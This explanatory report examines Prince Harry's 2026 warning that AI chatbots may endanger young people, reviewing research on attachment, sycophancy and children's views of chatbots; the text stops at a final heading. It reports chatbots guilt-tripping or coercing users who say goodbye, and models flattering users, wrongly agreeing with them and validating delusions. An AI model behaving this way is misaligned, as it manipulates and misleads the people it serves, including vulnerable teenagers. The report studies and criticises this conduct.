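# Prince Harry's September 2026 warning that AI chatbots may endanger young people more than social media

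## What Prince Harry said and what he was comparing

On 23 September 2026, Prince Harry, Duke of Sussex and younger son of King Charles III, told a conference in New York that social media had captured people's attention and that AI was now after their attachment. The Associated Press (AP) reported the speech as a warning that chatbots which offer companionship are more dangerous to young people than social media. AI chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Some companies offer them as friends, partners or confidants, but people of all ages also bring their private troubles to chatbots sold as office tools or homework helpers. Parents, courts and legislatures are now arguing over how this affects young people.

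### The speech

Harry spoke on the second and final day of the annual meeting of the Clinton Global Initiative (CGI), which the Clinton family convenes in New York alongside the UN General Assembly. The meeting brings together philanthropists, companies, governments and charities. Its 2026 theme was "How Do We Get It Right?", according to the CGI press release in War Child's *CGI mobilizing top philanthropists and funders next month to fill critical gaps* (2026). Harry's session was titled "Getting Disruption Right", according to Geo News' *Prince Harry's witty comeback after AI interrupts his major speech* (2026).

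Tanno's CNN report, *Prince Harry calls AI the ‘ultimate sycophant,’ urging swift slowdown* (2026), quotes him most fully. "Social media learned how to capture our attention," Harry told the audience, while AI "is learning how to enter our relationships". He added, "It doesn't just want your attention; it wants your attachment." He described something that a person confides in, that remembers them and that claims to understand. He called it "the ultimate sycophant" and said that for a child "that distinction matters enormously".

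Harry's line about attachment can't be tested as worded, because software doesn't want anything. The plainest reading is that companies build and train chatbots in ways that make users attached, and that the companies benefit when this happens. His other remarks support that reading. He said systems such as chatbots aim to "find you, hook you, exploit you, break and then blame you", and he accused companies of disowning what they had built and blaming parents and children instead.

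He cited as evidence a lawsuit alleging that chatbots contributed to the deaths of teenagers who had asked them questions that, in his words, "no child should have been left alone to ask an algorithm". Tanno does not name the case, and the quoted passages contain no research.

Harry praised moves in several countries to restrict children's access to social media and hold technology companies to account, but said that "bans, settlements and payouts are incomplete remedies", according to the AP report published by ABC News as *Prince Harry warns AI chatbots can be more dangerous than social media* (2026). He spoke a month after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over its effects on teenagers. He asked for a slowdown in AI development and for innovation that puts trust and safety first. He said that even the people who build these systems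 warn of what happens if "capability outruns safety and human control".

That last worry is different from the worry about attachment. A slowdown would hold back future systems, but the chatbots Harry described are already on children's phones. Someone could accept everything he said about companionship and still think a slowdown is the wrong way to address it, or favour a slowdown for reasons unrelated to children.

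Prince Harry delivered the speech in two parts because the teleprompter failed. It stopped working just after he said, "We do not have years for what comes next." He paused, added "And that's it", paced about and walked off. RTL's *Bei Rede über KI* (2026) reports that he returned about 40 minutes later. He joked that AI had got into his speech and that it was interesting to see what had concerned it so much.

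### His words and the headline

The claim that made the headlines may not be Harry's. AP's opening sentence says he warned that companion chatbots are "even more dangerous to young people than social media", but AP does not put those words in quotation marks. ABC News softened them in its headline to "can be more dangerous", and AsiaOne's *Prince Harry warns that AI chatbots may be more dangerous* (2026), which runs the same AP text, softened them to "may be". Neither AP nor Tanno quotes him using the word "dangerous" about chatbots. AP does quote him as saying, "The technology is more persuasive, more intimate, and more powerful." Both outlets printed only parts of the speech, so he may have made the stronger claim in a part they left out.

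The gap matters for checking the warning, because evidence that a technology is persuasive and intimate does not show that it harms the people who use it. Such a technology could in principle do a lonely teenager good. The paraphrase also narrows the subject. Harry's quoted sentences are about "AI" and "the technology", while AP specified chatbots for companionship. His description of something people confide in fits those products well, but it also fits others.

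### From social media to AI

Two years earlier, at the same event, Harry had talked about social media. In The Star's *Prince Harry says kids 'can't wait' in call to tackle online harm* (2024), he called the online world a "pervasive threat" to children and social media a "human experiment" that had replaced a "human experience". LBC's *Harry warns ‘our kids can’t wait’ in call for change* (2024) reported that he wanted immediate action. According to the AP story on ABC News, he had said that social media contributed to an "epidemic" of anxiety, depression and social isolation among the young. Archewell Foundation's *Our Families* (2024) describes how he showed photographs of dead children as they appear on the lock screens of their parents' phones. Archewell, the charity that he and his wife Meghan ran, used the speech to promote The Parents Network, its support group for families who have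 suffered harm online.

Accounts differ on when the network began. AP mentions the announcement of its founding together with the 2024 speech, while GB News' *Prince Harry and Meghan Markle unveil plans to safeguard children* puts the launch in 2022 and says its original purpose was to help American families who had lost a child to suicide after trouble on social media. Either way, the network first focused on social media feeds and bullying, before companion chatbots were much of a public issue.

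Harry and Meghan added chatbots to their campaign in October 2025. Associated Press' *Prince Harry and Meghan invite families to join their push* (2025) reported that they spoke of an "explosion of unregulated artificial intelligence" at a mental health gala in New York that honoured them as humanitarians of the year. Harry criticised the chatbots of Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, and cited tests by the advocacy group ParentsTogether, whose investigators had posed as children. The Parents Network announced a partnership with the group at the same time. The complaint then was mainly about harmful replies, and attachment to chatbots became its focus only in 2026.

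Later that month the couple signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The other signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two American conservative commentators, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* named to show the range of the list. The statement concerned systems that nobody had yet built, not children's use of chatbots. Harry's 2026 call for a slowdown comes from this side of his campaigning.

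He and Meghan also continued their work on children through their foundation, which in November 2025 published interviews with 106 people aged 10 to 25 in five countries about digital media and AI. ARY News described the interviews in *Prince Harry, Markle release joint statement after Princess Kate’s keynote* (2025). Interviews on that scale can show what some young people worry about, but not how common those worries are.

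On 31 March 2026, Prince Harry gave a keynote in Washington to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The agenda, IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2026), said he would discuss whether the digital world is "breaking or bridging society". *Prince Harry opens up on the 'personal cost' of his battles* (Nanan-Sen, 2026) reported that he told an audience of 4,000 about his seven years of litigation against three British media organisations and used the experience to attack technology companies for treating exploitation as normal.

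By June, the couple had welcomed new British measures on children's online safety but said that such steps "do not fix the problem at its source" (Office of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, *UK Takes A Step Toward Online Safety*, 2026). They see the source as design, and argue that platforms should be safe when companies release them and that children's wellbeing should come before engagement and profit. In his September speech, Prince Harry applied the same argument to chatbots.

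Some of the press was unkind about the speech, mostly because of the teleprompter. The German tabloid Express called the appearance embarrassing and said it ended in laughter (*Rede abgebrochen*, 2026). In July, Sykes had already accused Harry of demanding compassion from others while showing none to the people he took to court (*Charlotte Griffiths’ Pens Devastating Takedown of Prince Harry's Cruel Idiocy*, 2026). Neither piece bears on whether chatbots hurt children. A more relevant reservation is that Harry speaks as a father and a campaigner who has spent years among bereaved families. He has good reason to care and knows the worst cases closely, but he can't judge from those cases alone how typical they are.

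### The technologies

Every chatbot of the kind Harry described runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it knows. After "I had a terrible day at" it might give "school" 40% and "work" 35%, and divide the rest among thousands of others. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, building the reply token by token. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, which is one way it can learn to flatter users.

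A chatbot is an application built around such a model. Before each reply, the application sends the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's newest message. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot asks a girl on Friday how Tuesday's exam went, the application has stored a note about the exam and added it to the text. Harry's "thing that remembers you" is technically a file of notes, though it may not feel that way to the girl.

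A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. A companion chatbot's instructions typically give it a name, a temperament and often a relationship to the user. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot that a company sells for many tasks. Both can run on the same language model, but they differ in their instructions, the design of the application and how people use them. Companies do not control that use, and a boy who tells ChatGPT about his day every night is using a general-purpose assistant as a companion.

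Lawmakers have to decide which kind of chatbot they mean. In 2026 Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) received two separate bills for study, one on AI chatbots in general and one on companion chatbots and minors (JCOTS, *Supplementary Report*, 2026). Harry does not separate assistants from companion chatbots in his quoted remarks, and his warning seems to cover both. Families have sued over deaths that followed the use of each kind, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

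Social media, the other half of the comparison, is a loose term. It takes in messages between friends and public comments as well as the recommender feed, a stream of posts that software ranks by how likely the user is to react to them. In a simple version, the software estimates the probability of each reaction to a post, multiplies it by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

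score = weight of a like × probability of a like + weight of a comment × probability of a comment + …

If a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A more provocative post, with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment, scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and appears higher on the screen. When Harry said that social media learned to capture attention, he was describing the effect of this kind of ranking.

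A social media feed selects from what other people have made, while a chatbot generates a new response to what one person has just typed. Some harms of social media, such as bullying by classmates, therefore have no direct counterpart in a private chat with a program, and a feed cannot reply to a child who describes a bad night. The two overlap in practice, because Snapchat and Instagram include chatbots and many teenagers use both social media and chatbots.

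### The claims inside the warning

Taken apart, the warning as the press reported it contains five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Chatbots win attachment. Heavy use is not enough to show this. Attachment means an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from another and is distressed at losing them, so researchers have to look for comfort-seeking and for distress when a chatbot changes or disappears.
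2. Children are especially open to it. Testing this takes a comparison between children and adults, or between younger and older children, who use similar chatbots.
3. Chatbots persuade more than social media does. Experiments can measure how far a conversation shifts people's opinions or choices and set that beside the effect of posts, videos or written messages.
4. Chatbots harm young people. The difficulty is that unhappy teenagers may be likelier to seek out a chatbot in the first place, in which case users would be worse off than non-users even if the chatbot did nothing to them.
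5. The harm exceeds that of social media. This is the hardest to test, because it needs a common measure for two technologies with different histories and different numbers of users.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. A child can be attached to a chatbot without being harmed, and a chatbot can do harm without persuading anyone of anything, for instance if a teenager uses it instead of sleeping. "More dangerous" could also mean either a greater risk to each child who uses a technology or more total harm across all children. A product that badly hurts a few of its users could be more dangerous in the first sense, while social media could still be more dangerous in the second because it reaches far more children.

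## How chatbots encourage attachment

People's attachment to chatbots shows most clearly when a company takes away a chatbot or one of its features. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported something close to grief, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp recount in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). People can also become attached to general-purpose assistants. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT, on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the model's users, who had saved it from retirement once before and found its successor cold. OpenAI said they made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, which Fortune calculated as about 100,000 people a day. Harry's line about attachment fits this small group well.

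### What makes a program feel like a friend

A chatbot's personality starts in the developer's instructions. They might describe a sarcastic nineteen-year-old called Mia who is the user's oldest friend, and the language model then writes as such a person plausibly would. Companion apps sell these characters. Replika advertises "The AI companion who cares", PolyBuzz offers more than 20 million characters, and Character.AI lets users write their own.

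General-purpose assistants have milder default personalities, but companies work on those too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o within a year that focused on "personality and helpfulness". OpenAI says ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", but that people may use it that way because of its conversational style. Users can also ask it to play a character.

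Either kind of chatbot can use stored notes so that a girl doesn't have to explain again who her father's new girlfriend is. Both also answer within seconds at any hour. At three in the morning, a chatbot may be the only source of comfort available to her, and it has no problems of its own to discuss. This constant availability matters for attachment because a person who seeks comfort from the same source every night has many chances to form the habit.

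Both kinds can also speak, which adds tone, pace and laughter to the words. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the advanced voice mode of May 2024 prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected its users.

A chatbot can mirror a user's feelings without being specifically designed to. In human writing, sympathy usually follows a sentence like "my best friend has stopped talking to me", so a model trained to continue human writing tends to respond with sympathy. Training on people's ratings of its replies can strengthen this tendency.

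A language model does nothing between conversations, so developers have to build a way for it to send unprompted messages. They set a timer that gives the model an instruction, such as to ask about the user's weekend, and the phone displays the result as a notification. To the user, it looks as though a friend has thought of them. Unprompted messages are mainly a feature of companion apps. When a general-purpose assistant writes first, it is more often because the user has asked for a reminder or a regular briefing.

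### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps can also make it awkward to leave. In their Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In each of three collections of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged each reply. PolyBuzz responded with emotional manipulation in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average across those five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never responded this way.

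About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Around a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others tempted the user with a reason to stay or described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye.

The test recorded what the chatbots wrote but could not establish why. A company may have written the clinginess into the chatbot's instructions, or the model may have learned it from romantic fiction. On Character.AI, the user who created the character may have asked for it. Flourish shows that a company can build a companion chatbot that isn't clingy.

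To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot it had built, then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell in reply stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got one of four pushier lines, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", stayed 42 to 63 seconds on average, depending on the line.

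People stayed longer because the hook made them curious, not because they were enjoying the conversation, and the pushier lines drew some angry replies. The team read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had said again that they were leaving. Many said so politely, and one offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared five minutes of prior conversation with fifteen. The hook worked equally well after both, which is a reason not to treat these results as evidence of attachment. A line that keeps someone talking after only five minutes of conversation works by arousing curiosity. Guilt might keep a child talking to a character they have talked to for a year, but the experiments included no children or long relationships.

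In the last experiment, 1,137 adults said how they would react to such messages from a fictional company. The needy and coercive messages made them more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others. The curiosity hook did not, even though it had kept people engaged longest. A company that cares only about usage and reputation therefore has good reason to prefer the curiosity hook.

### How training can favour flattery

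Some companion apps use manipulative farewells, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise in any chatbot. The most commonly suspected cause is preference training, which adjusts a language model to produce replies that people rate more highly.

Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

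P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score pulls ahead. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies without moving too far from the model it started as. In the form that *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) uses, training maximises

average reward − α × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

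KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. The number α sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

Suppose that raters compare a flattering reply, A, with a candid one, B, and prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and the formula turns them into a reward gap of ln 1.5, about 0.405. For two replies, the model that maximises the objective has

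new odds = starting odds × exp((rA − rB) / α)

If the model starts out equally likely to flatter or be candid, and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of flattery after training are exp(4.05), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model now flatters about 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred candour. With a penalty weight of 1, it would flatter 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred flattery, so the lighter penalty greatly amplifies a mild preference.

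The calculation assumes unlimited ratings and a model that reaches the optimum exactly, but developers have limited data and usually stop training earlier. It also assumes that the two replies differ only in flattery, when a candid reply may be more accurate and raters may reward it for that. Developers combine several reward signals, some of which can penalise flattery. The result also depends on the starting point. A model that initially gives one flattering reply for every nine candid ones ends up giving about six flattering replies for every candid one, instead of 58.

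Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, add that even if raters usually prefer the flattering reply, a few strong preferences against it can outweigh many weak preferences for it. If flattery wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons and 2% in a tenth, its average reward is slightly lower than candour's, and gentle training will make the model flatter less.

They also tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce agreement, depending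 on the question.

Some raters come close to the 60% in the example. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in two collections and 52.5% of the time in the third. In the calculation above, 52.5% gives odds of less than 3 to 1.

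Much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. The collections differed most over false claims about morals or relationships. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, chose the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values, raters chose the less agreeable reply 2 points more often. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by choosing raters and instructions carefully.

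Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Before preference training, developers normally train a model on example replies they consider good. After that earlier stage, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

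This result weakens the common explanation that raters taught chatbots to flatter, but companies are still responsible because they choose the example replies. A developer who picks warm, validating examples introduces some flattery before raters judge any replies. The makers of ChatGPT and the large companion apps do not publish intermediate versions of their models in this way, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them.

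Training a chatbot on well-meant values such as supportiveness can also make it agree with users too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write marking criteria for such values. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" users' views and penalized replies that challenged them. The team then trained a small model using an AI judge that applied either the criteria or their opposites. Across 20 values picked because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, the original criteria produced 3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than their opposites did. For supportiveness alone, the difference was almost 6 points. The effect is modest, but companion apps promise to be supportive.

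### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's own account, the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

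OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 2 May, it explained more fully that it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

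Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

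People already felt close to ChatGPT before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, people were writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to say that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still flatter users, some far more than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims that called for care or correction. When given no information about the user, the models wrongly agreed in 0.2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. They did so most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average of 34% of the time, compared with 14% for the most open-minded users.

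Memory made this worse. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The notes that make a chatbot seem like a friend can therefore also make it less honest, although the small rise in Claude shows that this is avoidable. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none from late 2026.

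In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. By default, its answers matched the user's stated view 72% of the time on one set of opinion questions. Telling it to put accuracy first cut that to 55%. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy was 60% by default and 82% with those instructions.

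These scores depend on how researchers word the questions and mark the replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement changes the result substantially, and that researchers often use AI judges without checking them against human opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their AI judge, which matched the human majority on 92% of 299 replies. The differences between models are too large to be explained by marking errors at that rate.

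### What flattery does to people

People trust flattering chatbots more and intend to come back to them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

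The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot flattered them rated themselves 25% more in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those whose chatbot disapproved. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, and people given the flattering chatbot in the live experiment were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

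A warm, human-like tone did not change how far the advice swayed people, and neither did telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. The endorsement itself swayed them, so labelling a companion chatbot as a machine may not protect its users from flattery.

Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return to a chatbot after a single exchange, although the study's title uses the word "dependence". Intending to return falls well short of emotional dependence, which is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other support. The study also used a disapproving chatbot as the comparison, and most people would be less inclined to return to a chatbot that disapproves.

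Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, and another 198 to get help with emails, using GPT-5.4-mini either as it came or with instructions that made it more accurate or more flattering. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A company would therefore gain little approval by making this model more flattering, but might lose some by removing the flattery it already has.

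### Who wants the attachment

If the replies that make people feel close also get good ratings, preference training favours them. This can happen without the chatbot wanting anything or anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that each looked sensible, and the company's employees did not set out to make people dependent.

Ratings of single replies measure approval, though, not attachment. A company's choice of which version to release can favor attachment more directly. OpenAI tests new versions on a small number of users and looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. If people return more often to the version they feel close to, that version has an advantage.

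Companion apps have a more obvious incentive to encourage attachment. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in the case of PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, advertising, so users who are too attached to a character to leave are valuable to them. De Freitas and colleagues describe apps where sessions last as long as on gaming platforms but many users eventually leave.

OpenAI denies that it works this way. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and argued that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI has a financial reason for this, because a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs more to serve the longer they chat but brings in no more money.

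The post also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. This measure doesn't distinguish people who return every day because ChatGPT is useful from those who return because they are lonely. So OpenAI can truthfully say that it does not aim to increase the time people spend on ChatGPT and still reward attachment.

New York Times reporting suggests that the pressure to keep users engaged is real. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In spring 2025 OpenAI had also overruled the team responsible for the chatbot's tone when it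 raised concerns about the flattering model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further, summarising the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to increase interaction.

A growth target does not prove that OpenAI pursued growth through attachment, since a better homework helper would also bring people back. OpenAI has also made decisions that went against its usage figures. It withdrew a version that test users had liked, released a safer one that appealed to people less, and retired GPT-4o despite protests from its most devoted users, though so few of them remained that the company lost little by retiring it. Companion apps would find it harder to make the same defence. An assistant has done its job when the user closes it and gets on with the day, but an app that shows advertisements between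 messages from a make-believe girlfriend loses money when the user leaves.

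## How children and teenagers understand a machine that talks like a person

The experiments on clingy farewells and flattery tested only adults, so they can't show whether children are easier to win over. Several experts warned in 2026 that children are especially likely to mistake a simulated connection for a human one. That warning can mean two things. A four-year-old may believe there is a person in the phone, and a parent can try to explain that there isn't. A fourteen-year-old may know that the chatbot is software and still feel lost without it, and then there is no mistake to correct. Harry's line about attachment could be true of that fourteen-year-old even if hardly any child believed a chatbot was a person.

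### Pretend empathy

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist and sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied how people relate to computers since about 1980, as she told Kane, DelViscio and colleagues in *What happens when AI becomes your friend?* Her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, makes an argument close to Harry's. According to her department's page about the book, MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy*, social media took people's attention and AI now targets "our capacity for attachment".

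Turkle uses "pretend empathy" to mean sympathetic words from something that feels nothing. In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she called the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots". She argues that when a chatbot writes "I'm worried about you", people are biologically disposed to respond as if someone were worried.

People who get used to a chatbot's sympathy begin to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough", according to Turkle's website. They start to judge human conversation by what a chatbot can deliver, she told Hayes (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. A friend who is tired, disagrees or wants to talk about her own bad day may seem like hard work compared with a chatbot that is always supportive. Children and Screens' *Artificial Intimacy*, the page for a podcast interview with Turkle, also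 describes the danger that children will grow up thinking relationships with machines can replace those with people.

Turkle also has an argument that applies only to children, which is that they build an inner life out of the people around them. A girl whose grandmother often calms her down may later calm herself by imagining what her grandmother would say. Turkle told The Boston Globe that with a chatbot "there is nothing to bring inside", because there is no caring person (quoted in MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?*). But children also take comfort and advice from storybook characters, who don't care about them either. Researchers would have to follow children for years to find out whether a chatbot's comforting words do less good than a grandmother's, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

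Parents have told interviewers that their children firmly believed somebody was in the phone or computer, according to Kitson (2026) in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*. Kitson also quotes Turkle as saying that AI is affecting "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects". The Guardian reported a similar case from Ohio, where a father let his four-year-old talk to ChatGPT's voice mode about Thomas the Tank Engine so he could do his chores, and found him still chatting two hours later. The father wrote on Reddit that his son "thinks ChatGPT is the coolest train loving person in the world".

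These are parents' accounts of what their children believe, and in the Ohio case the father may have meant "person" as a joke. A small child also has good reason to think someone is in the phone, because real people, such as grandparents, talk to the child through it.

The people Turkle interviews may not resemble other users. In June 2025 she advertised on the social network Bluesky for people who talk to AI, including parents who use it with their children. For her book *Artificial Intimacy*, she spoke to people who use chatbots as confidants, therapists, carers and lovers, according to the publisher's description on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book. Long interviews with such people can show how a bond with a chatbot grew and what it feels like, but not how many children have one. They are also likely to miss children who tried a chatbot a couple of times and got bored.

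Turkle's argument doesn't depend on children being fooled, however. In Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), she said that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying, which is possible even when they know it is pretend. She also thinks people may bond with a robot before they mistake it for a living thing. Once they feel connected to it, she says in Kitson's article, "they start to think that it's alive". If she is right, a researcher who asks children on their first day with a chatbot whether it is alive will miss those who come to believe so later.

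### Why age might matter

Anthropomorphism means attributing thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not a person. Adults do it when they apologise to a voice assistant. Attachment is a separate concept, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain infants' ties to their caregivers.

People can become attached to something without seeing a mind in it, and the reverse is also possible. A toddler can be inconsolable without a blanket he has never thought of as having thoughts, and a family can joke about their robot vacuum cleaner's feelings without grieving when it breaks. But a lonely person may be prone to both. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, draw on a theory that people who lack company are more inclined to see a mind in something that responds to them. A chatbot that seems to understand is presumably also easier to get attached to.

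The usual explanation for why young children take a chatbot for a person is that they are still learning what is a person and what is not. Language is one of their best clues. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* explains that children, unlike language models, learn to speak within close relationships. Until recently, almost anything that could answer a child's questions was a person, so it is reasonable for a four-year-old who hears a friendly, fluent reply to suppose that somebody is there.

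Teenagers know what an app is, but in PhillyVoice's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026), three authors from UMass Chan Medical School argue that teenagers may still experience simulated relationships as real because they are forming a sense of self and often crave social validation. Kim and colleagues add that young teenagers are very sensitive to what their peers think of them and to trouble with family or friends. They also cite research on Snapchat's chatbot in which some teenagers described it as a friend similar to their human friends.

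These explanations rest mostly on what psychologists know about adolescence in general. They are plausible, but the same facts could support the opposite conclusion. For example, a boy who craves his classmates' approval may not care much about approval from an app that gives it to everyone.

### What younger children think they are talking to

Young children seem less confused about chatbots when researchers ask them directly than the parents' stories suggest. Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues (2025) in which 119 children aged four to eight each did a storytelling activity with either a chatbot, an adult in the room or an adult whose voice came through a speaker. The researchers then examined what mental abilities the children thought their partner had.

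The children generally credited the chatbot with some ability to think and act, but with less capacity to feel than the adult they could see. The contrast was less clear with the adult they could only hear. The chatbot was the same in both comparisons, so the likelier explanation is that the children credited an unseen adult with less feeling than a visible one, not that a voice made the chatbot seem human. Either way, young children seem to judge feeling partly by seeing a body, which they can't do in a voice conversation.

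Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer (2026) found a similar pattern among German primary school pupils, according to the same article. The pupils attributed some human qualities to a chatbot but not others. A child might believe, for instance, that it can think but not that it can feel pain. Yet most believed the chatbot genuinely wanted to help them, and many trusted it to solve problems and tell the truth. They were less sure that it could keep a secret.

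Children and teenagers can believe that a chatbot means well without believing it is a person or feeling attached to it. Their belief in its good intentions may still matter a good deal, because a child who knows that ChatGPT is a machine can take its advice as well meant.

### Parent or ChatGPT

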